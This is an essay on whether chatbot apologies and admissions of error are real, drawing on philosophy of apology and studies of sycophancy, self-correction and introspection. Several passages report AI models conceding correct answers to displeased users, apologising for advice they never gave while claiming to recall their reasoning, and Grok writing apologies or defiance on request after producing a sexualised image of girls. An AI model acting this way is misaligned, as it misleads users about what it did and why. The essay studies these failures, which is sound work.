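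| The victim | Treats the victim as a moral agent; reaches the victim | She says it to Ben, not just to a friend |
| The speaker's attitude | Conveys unconditional regret; has sincere intentions; comes with fitting emotions | She is sorry, and would be even if Ben hadn't complained |
| The future | Commits the speaker to reform and redress | She pays his bus fare and checks the hours next time |

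Smith treats the list as a benchmark, not as conditions that every apology must meet. Most human apologies fall short of it too, so a chatbot's poor score doesn't show that it can't apologise.

In *The Apologetic Stance*, Helmreich (2015) tries to identify what an apology does that a full confession does not. He imagines that Jack has given away Jill's secret. When she questions him, he agrees that he did it, that it was wrong, that he regrets it because it was wrong, and that he won't do it again. Jill now knows everything an apology would have told her, but Jack still hasn't apologised.

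An apology doesn't require a display of feeling. Helmreich describes someone who waits outside an office to apologise to a person he has wronged, but feels no pang of regret when the moment comes. He still owes the apology and can still make it. A promise to reform can't be essential either, since people make good apologies to dying friends.

Helmreich's own answer is that if Ana carries on exactly as before after misleading Ben, she treats him as someone it was acceptable to mislead, whatever she privately thinks. Paying his bus fare doesn't fully change this, because she would also pay if she thought it acceptable to mislead people and then compensate them. When she apologises, she offers what she can, acknowledges that it is less than she owes, and asks him to accept it anyway.

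Helmreich calls this *taking a stance*. Ana accepts a claim about how Ben should be treated, is disposed to act on it, and acts on it because she accepts it. By apologising, she also gives Ben the right to hold her to it. If she snaps at him an hour later for still being annoyed, he can fairly complain that she is going back on her apology.

### The case against chatbot apologies

Magnus and colleagues describe a user who opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that one of its earlier answers had cost him $130. Copilot said it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this could be, and that it wanted to help make things right. Magnus and colleagues compare this to a bank playing a recorded "We apologize for the delay" to customers on hold. Copilot's message is wordier and fits the occasion better, but they think it is worth no more as an apology.

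They know of no scholar who defends the opposite view. They argue the point anyway because users may respond to a chatbot's apology as they would to a person's, even if on reflection they would dismiss it as empty.

Magnus and colleagues argue partly from language. They doubt that chatbots have beliefs or intentions, and on a common view, a speaker can sincerely assert something only if she believes it and intends to communicate it. Even if chatbots could assert things, apologising would require more. An apology is a performative, an utterance that carries out an act, and this takes a certain agency and social standing, just as someone must be the umpire to call a play.

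*AI Wellbeing* (2025) disputes the premise about beliefs. It argues that, on a wide range of philosophical theories, language agents have beliefs and desires. These agents are programs that use a language model and store their observations and plans as ordinary sentences. The paper accepts that some theories might exclude them because their inner workings are so different from people's.

The umpire comparison helps Magnus and colleagues less than it seems to. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025, and when the system calls a ball out, the player loses the point. The tournament's rules gave the system the standing to make that call, and nobody had to decide whether it believed anything. A museum could likewise authorise its chatbot to apologise to visitors and refund their tickets, but the apology would then seem to come from the museum.

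Another argument concerns the word "I". When Ben hears Ana say "I am angry", he comes to believe that Ana is angry, not that he is. A chatbot produces first-person sentences because its training text was full of them, and Magnus and colleagues think repeating other people's first-person language can't give a chatbot first-person beliefs, so even if it believed that an answer was wrong, it would lack the belief "I gave that answer".

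The philosopher John Perry has a well-known example of what that further belief adds. He followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him about the mess. He knew all along that somebody was making a mess, but he didn't stop to fix his own bag until he realised that he was the shopper he was looking for. This suggests a way to test the argument. If a model has anything like a first-person belief about an error, it should treat an error in its own text differently from the same error in someone else's.

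### Would it help to pretend?

Mallory holds that users can learn from a chatbot by pretending that it asserts things. Magnus and colleagues accept this for the sake of argument, but deny that pretending works for apologies.

Magnus and colleagues think that pretending a chatbot apologises is like a child's game of firefighters on the sofa. The child cares about the imagined fire engine, not the real sofa. Similarly, the user gets to imagine that the chatbot has regrets and intentions, but learns nothing about anything else.

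This claim seems too strong. If Ben pretends that the chatbot is apologising for its answer about the museum, he can infer that he shouldn't rely on that answer, which is a fact about the world that matters to him. Magnus and colleagues could reply that he would have learned the same thing from "that answer was wrong", without the pretence.

They do allow that users could learn how serious an error was from a chatbot's apologies if it apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none. Suppose it apologised briefly for getting the museum's hours wrong and at length for getting the dose of a medicine wrong. Ben might then realise that he should ring a pharmacist. If he complained about a correct answer and the chatbot refused to apologise, he would have some reason to think the answer was right.

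Chatbots don't yet reliably own their mistakes and apologise for them. In the experiment by Alnasser and colleagues, models apologised more often when the user was harsher, and they often kept the claim they apologised for. A user who relies on such apologies to judge how serious an error was might instead be seeing the effect of his own harshness.

Even apologies graded by the seriousness of the error would only give the user information, as a good gauge does. "This is a serious error, so check the dose before taking any more" would give the same information without expressing regret. That information is a reason for designers to make apologies track errors, but it doesn't bring the chatbot closer to taking a stance towards Ben. Magnus and colleagues accept this, since they expect better chatbots to reproduce more of Smith's features without feeling remorse or taking responsibility.

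### Moral agency, and how much of it answerability needs

The remaining argument starts from the purpose of apologies, which is to repair relationships. When Ana apologises to Ben, she acknowledges that he is someone she shouldn't have misled. If Ben accepts, he treats her as accountable for what she says and able to keep a commitment to do better. Each has to recognise the other as a moral agent who can change their conduct on purpose.

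Magnus and colleagues think chatbots can't stand in this relation, even if they have beliefs and intentions. Chatbots can't make plans or keep up long relationships, because many of them lose the whole exchange when the user closes the window. If a chatbot performs better after an apology, that doesn't mean the apology expressed a change of heart. Chatbots also tend to apologise to anyone who complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. A person who did this merely to smooth things over might be showing deference, but her apologies would carry little weight.

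Defenders of chatbots can use Helmreich's theory to answer the point about memory. Strangers who will never meet again can apologise to each other, and a son can apologise to his dying father. Such an apology is sincere if the speaker would act on it if the relationship continued, so the fact that a relationship ends with the conversation does not by itself rule out a sincere apology.

But Ben may come back the next day. If the chatbot kept no notes, it will treat him as though nothing had happened, which is how Helmreich describes a wrongdoer who never apologised. The son would treat his father differently if his father recovered, but a chatbot without notes has no such disposition. If it had kept notes, it could ask Ben whether he ever got to the museum and check the hours before recommending another visit. That would be part of what Helmreich requires, though it would still be unclear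 whether the chatbot did it because it accepted that it had wronged Ben.

A critic could also grant that chatbots aren't moral agents and still want them to owe users reasons for their claims. Some philosophers of technology have developed accounts of answerability along these lines. Vallor and Vierkant, in *Find the Gap* (2024), point out that people, too, often don't know why they acted and have limited control over their actions. People still hold one another responsible, partly because doing so helps them become more responsible agents. Vallor and Vierkant think this forward-looking approach could extend to automated systems. For them, the important difference between people and these systems is *vulnerability*. People who hold each other responsible can hurt each other, whereas a system can hurt a user but the user can't hurt it in any comparable way. This is close to Butlin and Viebahn's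 point that losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot.

*Responsible Agency Through Answerability* (Hatherall, Vallor and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype dialogue agent that helps the people responsible for an automated system give answers to those it affects. The agent can help explain what went wrong without being at fault. Under this arrangement, Ben could get an explanation from the museum's chatbot and an apology from the museum, if somebody there reads his complaint.

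### Apologies for things that never happened

Smith expects the person who apologises to be responsible for the wrong. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, tested whether ChatGPT would apologise for things it hadn't done. In a new conversation with no history, she complained that it had advised her start-up to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised and said it had given too much weight to the candidate's charisma and commanding presence. It also apologised for advising her to trade a cow for three beans and for releasing cloned dinosaurs in Central Park, and said it was already sending in robotic ducks to lead the dinosaurs away.

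Shane also tried a mundane example, since anyone might play along with a joke about a giraffe. She told ChatGPT that it had made her plant her radishes too late. It had given no such advice, but it apologised and said it had based its advice on the date of the last frost, which suits tomatoes and beans better than radishes. It promised to tailor future advice more closely to radishes.

The radish apology does fairly well against Smith's list. It names the error, accepts responsibility, gives a plausible cause and commits the speaker to reform. But the error never happened. Austin says that a statement about John's children is void if John has no children, because it refers to nothing. An apology for advice that nobody gave seems void for much the same reason, even if it fits the complaint.

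In ChatGPT's defence, a chatbot without a record of earlier conversations can't check what it said last month, and users who complain about old advice are often telling the truth. A person who couldn't remember the day in question might say, "If I told you that, I'm sorry." Copilot's reply to the man who had lost $130 was somewhat similar, since it asked what the topic had been. ChatGPT went wrong by also claiming to remember its reasoning, much as it did with the user in Erdal's thesis who wanted a link to a laptop driver.

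In January 2026, several news reports quoted an apology by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, for producing a sexualised image of young girls. Grok had written it after a user asked for a heartfelt apology. Ars Technica pointed out that Grok had also posted a message telling its critics to deal with it, after another user asked for a defiant non-apology.

A press officer might draft both letters for her employer, and nobody would ask which one she meant. The employer apologises by choosing the apology and signing it. The reports that quoted Grok's contrition treated a draft as a signed letter. This case is clear-cut because users named the attitude they wanted. An ordinary complaint is a less explicit request for contrition, but Shane's test suggests that it can be enough to produce it.

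### Can a model recognise its own words?

A chatbot could own a mistake in a weaker sense if it could tell which words it had produced itself. It can't tell this from the conversation's text alone, since a developer may have prefilled part of the chatbot's side.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). In one example, he gave Claude a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled "bread" as Claude's answer. When he then asked whether Claude had meant to say that, Claude usually said it was an accident.

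He then repeated the test, but steered Claude's activations towards the idea of bread in the text before the prefilled answer. Claude now accepted the word as its own much more often, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. Steering towards some other word didn't have this effect.

The result suggests that Claude decides whether it meant a word partly by drawing on its earlier activations, which contain traces of what it was likely to say, and not just by checking whether the word makes sense in the conversation. That is some evidence against the claim that a model's "I" only echoes its training text. But Lindsey also made Claude take responsibility for a word that he had written, so the check can go wrong. He stresses that such abilities are unreliable and depend heavily on the situation. An out-of-place word is also easier to disown than a believable falsehood about opening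 hours.

In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own side of the conversation, then checked whether the model corrected it. On average, the 14 models he tested failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own text that they could correct when the error came from the user. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89.3%, so the models evidently had the ability to correct their own errors but didn't use it.

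The models do distinguish their own text from other people's, by the test that Perry's shopper suggested. But while he dealt with the torn bag once he knew it was his, the models were more likely to leave an error uncorrected when it appeared as theirs. One plausible cause is that people mostly write polished answers for models to learn from, and these seldom contain a mistake followed by its correction.

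The models hadn't made the errors Tsui inserted, but they still continued from the inserted text. Claude, by contrast, disowned "bread" when Lindsey asked about it. Ownership may therefore depend partly on whether anyone asks. A model can build on a sentence in its own side of the conversation and then, when questioned, say it never meant it.

### Who is "I"?

When Ana says "I'm sorry I misled you", the same person made the claim, regrets it and will be there next week. With a chatbot, whatever made the claim may not be what regrets it or what will be there next week.

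In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers asks what a user is talking to. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the candidates Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware running it, a virtual instance of the model, and a thread. The model is an abstract object, defined by its weights and shared by all its users. The hardware is a poor candidate because a company may use a different machine for each reply. Chalmers concludes that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation.

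*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a forum post about his paper, explains this with an online shopping cart. Machines around the world may store and update the cart, but shoppers can put a book in it and find the book there later. The cart is real even though it isn't any single machine. In the same way, the speaker in Ben's conversation could last from one reply to the next while the hardware changed.

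The table adds the *character*, the apparent person whom the model's text presents and whose manner and opinions are steady. It shows how well each candidate would fit as the author of an apology.

| Who "I" might be | Did it make the mistake Ben is complaining about? | Will it be there to do better next time? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes, if the same version answered him | Yes, until the developer replaces them, but the apology leaves them unchanged |
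| The machine that computes the apology | Perhaps not; another machine may have computed the mistake | Only by chance |
| The conversation | Yes, if the mistake is in this conversation; no, if it was in an earlier one | Only if Ben returns to this conversation |
| The character | Yes, if one character lasts across conversations | Yes, if it reappears, but it may remember nothing |

Within one conversation, Chalmers's answer works well. The thread that apologises for getting the museum's hours wrong is the same one that made the mistake, and it can do better for as long as Ben keeps talking to it. But a thread that apologises for last month's advice is apologising for something said before it existed. It is like a new employee apologising for a predecessor's mistake, which she can do only on behalf of the firm.

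Chalmers credits this entity with *quasi-beliefs*, without claiming that it has a mind like ours. He means that we can interpret its behaviour as if it held certain beliefs, and he leaves open whether these are beliefs proper. We could likewise speak of quasi-regret to describe what the chatbot does after an error, but that wouldn't tell Ben whether anybody has taken responsibility. Congdon thinks that by concentrating on the mechanics, Chalmers largely sidesteps the more interesting question of what we are interacting with.

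Of the candidates, the character most resembles someone who could be sorry. The philosopher Jonathan Birch regards the character as an illusion because several models may contribute to a single conversation, so he thinks no lasting mind is behind the replies. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against him in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that characters could plausibly be more than projections by the user. If they are right, a character might have the beliefs and intentions that Magnus and colleagues find missing.

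There may also be more than one character. Murray Shanahan describes a language model as role-playing a distribution of characters rather than a single fixed one. Each reply narrows the distribution, but the software could have produced other words and presented a different character. If Ben regenerates the reply, a stubborn character may replace the contrite one, even though his complaint and the model's weights haven't changed. That makes it hard to say that the first character spoke for the chatbot and the second didn't.

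### What developers ask of a model that has erred

Developers have to choose some wording for their models, whatever philosophers decide. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document, describes the character the company wants Claude to have. It says that Claude should "take ownership of its behavior and mistakes" and try to learn and grow in response, as an ethically mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for its models' behavior, has said since 2025 that models should be forthright with users, especially about mistakes that a reasonable user might find "surprising or consequential".

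The OpenAI rule calls for disclosure, which a model can provide by detecting an error and reporting it, regardless of who "I" refers to. Under the Anthropic passage, Claude should care about the consequences of what it did, which is closer to Helmreich's stance.

Magnus and colleagues worry that first-person apologies mislead users about who is responsible, and mention the option of avoiding the first person. They accept that apologetic wording may make chatbots easier to use, but want users to know that they are dealing with a machine and to know who is responsible when it fails. For Ben, outside the locked museum, a useful message might read: "The answer above was wrong. It gave Monday hours without a source. The museum is closed on Mondays, and its visitor desk handles complaints about this service."

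## What evidence would tell a revised commitment from its wording?

When the chatbot tells Ben, "I was wrong, it is 150 a night," there are at least four possible explanations:

- *Soothing*: Ben sounds displeased, and the model has learned to say things that calm displeased users.
- *Script*: the model continues the conversation as a corrected speaker would, much as a novelist writes the next line of dialogue.
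- *Report*: the model's internal estimate that the room costs 120 has fallen, and its reply expresses the change.
- *Withdrawal*: the model gives up its commitment to the 120. It stops relying on the figure, revises what rested on it, and accepts that Ben need not take its word on the matter without further support.

More than one of these explanations may be true. When Ana takes back a claim, she has usually stopped believing it, and she may also want to calm Ben down. For each explanation, the table shows what to expect if it alone were true.

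| Test | Soothing | Script | Report | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad challenges | Gives way to displeasure, with or without a reason | Gives way to whatever sounds like a convincing correction | Gives way if the challenge lowers the estimate, even when it shouldn't | Gives way to reasons, and looks or asks for one if the user gives none |
| Unprompted retraction | None | Only where the text seems to lead up to one | Likely when the estimate falls | Yes, even after the user has moved on |
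| Dependent claims | Stay as they were unless the user complains | Change where a reader would notice a conflict | Change only if the estimates for them fall too | All change, or the model suspends them |
| Later turns and actions | The old claim may return once the user is calm | Depend on how prominent the correction still is | Follow the new estimate while it lasts | Follow the correction until there is a new reason |
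| Costs | Accepts them if the user will notice | Accepts them if the character would | No prediction | Accepts them even if nobody will notice |
| Errors it never made | Apologises | Apologises if the complaint is plausible | Says whether the claim is true, whoever made it | Disowns them, or apologises only "if I said that" |
| Later claims on similar matters | Sound humbler while the user is annoyed | Sound humbler | Less confident only if the error bears on them | The model hedges them or checks first |

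The evidence in any single row is inconclusive. For instance, Ufeoshi and colleagues found that paying a cost didn't reliably predict cooperation, so a model that pays one isn't necessarily sincere.

The script hypothesis is the hardest to test, because a model that imitates a conscientious speaker well enough will also redo the total and drop the flight. Researchers would have to change how the conversation reads without changing the facts, for example by making the assistant's earlier replies gracious or stubborn. If the hypothesis is right, the model should admit the mistake after gracious replies and deny it after stubborn ones, whatever the hotel charges.

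### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Researchers put hotel price lists into a model's context and collect 500 right and 500 wrong answers about room rates. A user objects to every answer with the same sentence, "I don't think that's the rate." The user has been polite throughout half of the conversations and angry throughout the rest. The assistant's earlier replies are gracious in half and stubborn in half. The researchers use a probe to read the model's estimate for the first rate before and after the objection. Finally, they let the model book a trip within a budget.

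Suppose the model takes back 400 of the wrong answers and 30 of the right ones. Then 93% of the answers it takes back were wrong, so its admissions are useful to Ben. The researchers need four further comparisons to find out what produces these admissions.

| Hypothesis | What the researchers compare | A result that fits it | A result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | Wrong answers taken back with a polite and an angry user | 62% and 98% | 79% and 81% |
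| Script | Wrong answers taken back after gracious and stubborn earlier replies | 97% and 63% | 81% and 79% |
| Report | Admissions in which the estimate for the first rate had fallen | 92% | 25% |
| Withdrawal | Admissions after which the model booked according to the new rate | 94% | 40% |

A model that got 92% in the third comparison and 40% in the fourth would be reporting a change in its estimate without withdrawing the claim in the full sense.

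The last two comparisons also need controls. If the model books correctly only 42% of the time even when the conversation contained the right rate from the start, the 40% shows that it is bad at budgets, not that its admissions are empty. If its estimate falls just as often when it stands by its answer, the fall doesn't explain the admission.

### The same objection after right and wrong answers

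Several studies have run the simplest part of this experiment. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* tested two models with the same four objections after right and wrong answers to quiz questions. When the first answer was right, the models switched to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases. When it was wrong, they switched to the right one in only 12.5% and 14.0%.

The gap exaggerates the problem. Any answer that replaces a right one is wrong, but only one of the many possible replacements for a wrong answer is right. To judge whether an admission of error reflects a real change, we would need to know how often the models dropped their wrong answers, even if they replaced them with other wrong ones.

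Models can differ widely on this test. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), one model responded to "Are you sure?" by correcting seven wrong answers and changing two right answers to wrong ones. Another corrected six wrong answers but changed 72 right ones to wrong, which reduced its number of right answers from 133 to 67.

*Who Flips?* (2026) challenged only answers that were right to begin with, and says it did not study challenges to wrong ones. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on such a test. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* suggests this may be a real risk. In its tests, where half of the suggestions were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%, which makes Opus look far less sycophantic. But Opus also adopted only 27% of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, compared with Sonnet's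 98%.

A good reason in the conversation can also be hard to distinguish from something that only looks like one. Huang and Zhang replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to arithmetic problems with texts of their own. When the text gave only a correct value and verdict, Sonnet abandoned it 17 to 32 percentage points more often after an objection than without one. When the text included the full working, the increase was only 4 to 6 points. But flawed working also made Sonnet less likely to abandon the wrong answer it led to, at least when the user disputed the answer without proposing another. Sonnet still corrected the flawed working in 57% of replies to one such objection and 38% to another, so it wasn't simply deferring to anything that resembled a calculation.

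### Does it matter who will read the reply?

If models give way to soothe users, they should do so less when the user won't see the reply. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* tested this with GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and the two Claude models. Each question came with a user's mistaken belief about the answer. The researchers told the model either that the user would see its reply and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's mistake shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. A separate check confirmed that the models understood who would read their replies.

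This counts against one version of soothing, in which the model predicts what will please its current reader. It doesn't rule out a habit of conceding. A shop assistant who has apologised to customers for years may apologise to a mannequin she bumps into, and preference training could similarly leave a model with a tendency to concede even when nobody is there.

The researchers also told the models in both conditions that their score depended only on factual correctness, which may have discouraged attempts to please. They measured agreement rather than apologies. Alnasser and colleagues found that harsher users received more apologies and that most replies with an apology kept the original claim, so soothing may explain apologies better than it explains changed answers. A similar experiment could count the apologies a model writes for a private grader.

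### Whose mistake is it?

A claim is equally false whoever made it. If a model's admission only reports its estimate of whether a claim is true, the model should catch an error just as often when researchers move it from the model's side of the conversation to someone else's. If the admission withdraws a commitment, the model should respond differently in the two cases, since speakers retract their own mistakes and object to other people's, but it still has no reason to overlook its own.

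Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B changed its answer much less often when that answer was visible to it. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Gemma seems to have kept its answer more often because the answer was labelled as its own.

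Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, placed a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then presented the same claim, word for word, as a user's message, a calculator's output or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the model explicitly rejected the claim more often when it was relabelled in this way, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B rejected none of the arithmetic errors in its own reasoning, but 87% of those presented as memories.

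Part of this rise came from repeating the error and setting it apart from the surrounding text. Chen and colleagues ran a follow-up test that set the claim apart without giving it a new speaker, and they attribute the rest of the rise to the label. They also used only 30 cases per combination.

These results fit the script hypothesis quite well. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the examples that developers use to train models. In five ordinary collections, the median example contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. A model trained on few examples of speakers correcting themselves may continue its own mistake because that is a plausible continuation of the text.

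Tsui's main test used inserted errors, so it doesn't measure how often models miss mistakes they made themselves and could have caught. When he presented models' own uncorrected errors as the user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest.

Researchers can extend this test by complaining about an error that nobody made, as Janelle Shane did with her radishes. To distinguish a lack of memory from a lack of care, they should include the full conversation, which shows that the model never gave the advice.

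### Taking the words away and putting them in

Suppose the model is instructed not to apologise or say that it was wrong, and Ben objects to the hotel rate as before. If the model still uses 150 from then on, the correction didn't depend on those words. If it goes back to 120, the correction depended at least partly on them.

No published experiment seems to have imposed this ban and then checked the dependent claims, but models evidently can correct an error without admitting it. Chen and colleagues' models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong step in their reasoning. In writing tasks, Lin and colleagues' models revised their work more often than they acknowledged the correction.

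A silent correction may be enough for Ben if he is waiting for a booking, but if he has already told a friend that the room costs 120, he needs to know that the chatbot no longer stands by that figure. MacFarlane's example of Jim and the tomatoes shows that Ana hasn't retracted a claim just because she has stopped repeating it. Banning the words can show whether they cause the correction, but a model that follows the ban can't pass every test of withdrawal.

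Researchers could also run the reverse test by prefilling "I was wrong" after both right and wrong answers and letting the model continue. If the model then abandons its right answers as readily as its wrong ones, it is writing whatever would normally follow an admission. If it continues a right answer with "I was wrong to doubt it" or returns to that answer, something besides the prefilled words is guiding it. Prefilling a neutral phrase of the same length would show whether any interruption has the same effect.

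Tsui's experiment with "Wait" comes closest to this. Adding that word raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90% on problems with an inserted error, almost matching the 91% of a reasoning model in the same family. A word can therefore prompt a model to check its answer, rather than report the result of a check. But unlike "Wait", "I was wrong" assumes the answer was incorrect, so forcing a model to say it might lead it to change more answers but give worse ones.

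### Lowering the estimate

Yang and Jia showed that steering a model's estimate of whether its answer is correct controls whether the model takes the answer back. The next experiment would steer the estimate for "the room costs 120" after the model has built a budget on that rate. If the model withdraws the rate but keeps the 600 total and the flight recommendation, the estimate affects only that statement. If it also withdraws the total and the recommendation, the change has reached the conclusions that depend on the rate, as a withdrawal should.

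Steering could make the model less confident in everything it has written, including unrelated claims such as the airfare and the hotel's distance from the station. Researchers would have to check that the model still treated those claims as true, and that pushing the activations in a random direction didn't have the same effect as steering. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

Other work suggests that a correction may compete with the old claim instead of removing it. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) gave models pairs of sentences such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In a control, the Thursday sentence was about a dinner. In eight of nine models, the corrected statement made the odds of later predicting Thursday over Monday roughly 1.8 to 10 times as high as in the control. In six models, stopping the final prediction from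 drawing directly on the old sentence left this effect intact, because the old day still reached the prediction through the later text, including the correction.

*Lost with a Map* (2026) followed such updates for several turns. It masked either the old or the new value and measured how much each model's preference changed. Just after the update, the new value had more influence in all eight models. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the old value had more influence in the other four.

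Neither result shows that the models would state the old value, since it can affect the probabilities too weakly to change the answer. Similarly, Ana may still think of Thursday first after hearing that the meeting has moved, yet turn up on Monday. Whether she has withdrawn the old belief depends more on whether she still uses Thursday as a premise.

Internal evidence also needs more checking than it often gets. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction"* looked for a direction in the activations that would predict, before the model replied, whether it would give in to the user's objection. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. In a small pilot with Qwen, the direction scored 0.81 on the cases used to find it. The score fell to 0.58 with more data and questions that weren't used to find the direction. The corresponding scores for Llama were 0.71 and 0.55. The same method perfectly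 detected whether the user had objected, so it could find a direction when a strong one existed.

A researcher who stopped at 0.81 might have claimed to have found a capitulation mechanism. The negative result covers only two very small models, one position in the text and one simple kind of probe. Gupta and colleagues cite other work in which researchers traced capitulation to late layers that overrode an already correct internal representation. If this is common, many admissions don't report a changed estimate. To establish that, researchers would also have to show that the representation was the model's estimate and not just a trace of the right answer.

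Stated confidence is also hard to interpret. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) argues that the confidence a model expresses in words reflects its readiness to commit to an answer, while the probabilities it assigns to possible answers follow the evidence better. A chatbot that says "I'm only 60% sure" after an apology may therefore have become less ready to commit without becoming a better judge of hotel rates. Researchers would learn more by giving it a way to look up the next rate and seeing whether it does.

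### One answer from Claude

A philosopher can also apply Brandom's standard directly to a conversation. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, did this with three prompts to Claude Sonnet. The first asked, "Should governments ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends?" Muhammad read four commitments into the answer:

- Adults should generally be free to choose their relationships and technologies.
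- AI companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort".
- They also carry risks, such as dependency and the exploitation of emotional attachment.
- Governments should therefore regulate them, but a ban would be disproportionate.

The next prompt used harsher terms, including "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy", and asked Claude to reconsider. Claude accepted that these concerns were serious and called for stronger regulation, but it still opposed a ban, pointing out that we regulate social media rather than banning it. Muhammad objects that the appeal to free choice is weaker if companies exploit lonely people. Claude didn't revisit that appeal in this reply.

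The last prompt stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude agreed that this would create "significant tension" with its earlier claims and would weaken the premise that adults are making informed choices. It also said a ban would be easier to defend if the harm was severe and widespread. But it never said its claim about comfort was false, and it kept treating the evidence as hypothetical. Muhammad concludes that Claude described what a revision would involve without fully making one.

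I think this is too harsh on Claude's last answer. The studies were hypothetical, and a careful speaker may say what would follow from a finding without asserting that the finding is true. The claims also aren't clearly incompatible, since a product can comfort some isolated people and still worsen mental health on average.

Part of what Muhammad found missing is a form of words, Claude's admission that its earlier claim was false. A more apologetic model would easily supply that, perhaps without changing its policy. Muhammad also wanted Claude to accept the consequences, which is a better test, but three short replies leave little room to examine it.

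Muhammad acknowledges that the test is narrow. It covers one conversation on one subject, about a question on which reasonable people disagree, and has no comparison speaker. A stronger version would use real studies, challenge well-supported and badly supported claims in the same way, and repeat the conversation many times. It would also have the model draft a law later, to check whether the draft reflected the revised view.

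### Could a model simply learn the test?

A developer could train a model on all the comparisons above until it passed. This might not take much training. In Tsui's work, training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included self-correction closed 76% of the gap between its ability to catch its own errors and its ability to catch the user's.

Such a model may have learned more than the test. More than 98% of the training examples were on subjects other than mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical problems. People also learn to admit mistakes through training, much of it by their parents, and a speaker's retractions aren't empty just because someone taught her to make them.

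Researchers can avoid part of the problem by testing consequences that the training didn't reward. If the developer rewarded admissions, they can test bookings. If it rewarded bookings, they can test whether the model corrects a note in its memory that nobody mentioned. A model that passes many such tests can do much of what withdrawal requires. It still might not satisfy Magnus and colleagues, who expect better chatbots to reproduce more features of an apology without taking responsibility.

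### People make empty admissions too

Ben's brother may say "Sorry, my fault" about the hotel rate and then book the flight anyway. If we call the chatbot's admission empty on the same evidence, we should call his empty too. Kumaran and colleagues point to research in which people favour options they have already chosen, so Gemma's tendency to stick with its own answers isn't unique to machines.

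A fair standard therefore needs a human baseline. Researchers could hire people to give travel advice by text chat, with the same price lists, objections and budgets as the model. Raters who didn't know which advisers were human would record who abandoned correct answers, who revised the total and who booked the wrong flight. A second session a week later would show whose corrections lasted. If the model can remember the first session, the people should have their notes from it. If the people revised the total only 70% of the time, we couldn't dismiss a model for doing so 75% of the time.

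Muhammad replies that the comparison leaves out the practice around the speaker. People forget what they said, but others can remind them, point out the conflict and hold them to the revision. He cites Brandom's remark that "no pattern of moves a single individual might make" would be enough to give someone's states this kind of content. Ben can tell his brother next month, "You said that was your fault," and his brother will have to answer for it.

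That reply keeps the comparison from counting against people, but it also weakens Muhammad's own case against Claude. If no individual's moves are enough for commitment, Claude could have said exactly what he wanted and still not have been committed. His three prompts can show that its revision was incomplete, but he would need some other reason to conclude that it falls outside the practice.

### If commitment is a social status

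Suppose a chatbot makes entries in a museum's staff record and faces extra review if it can't defend them. Ben has an identical copy on his phone, and nobody keeps a record of what it tells him. Both copies say that the museum is open on Mondays, receive the same objection, and reply, "I was wrong." Their weights, activations and words are the same.

On Fenoglio's view, the copy at the museum might be able to withdraw a commitment if the museum had really given it a place in mutual assessment, but the copy on Ben's phone could not. Probing or steering the copies would not reveal this difference, because it lies in how other people treat them. But on a functional reading of Brandom, both copies withdraw the claim if they stop using it and revise what depended on it.

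Even without deciding between these readings, experiments can show whether models admit error after making mistakes or after users get angry, whether a model's estimate changes before it writes the admission, whether writing the admission causes the correction, and whether the booking itself gets corrected. The answers may differ between models. They would determine whether Ben should act on "I was wrong", and they could refute the claim that models always capitulate or the claim that they always mean it.

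Experiments can't settle whether a truth estimate is a belief, or whether extra review is bad for the chatbot and not just inconvenient for the museum. They also can't settle whether a system that does everything withdrawal requires still needs somebody to hold it to its word. But observation could show whether anybody does hold the museum's chatbot to its word. Researchers would have to study the staff rather than the model, and see what they do the next time one of the chatbot's entries turns out to be false.
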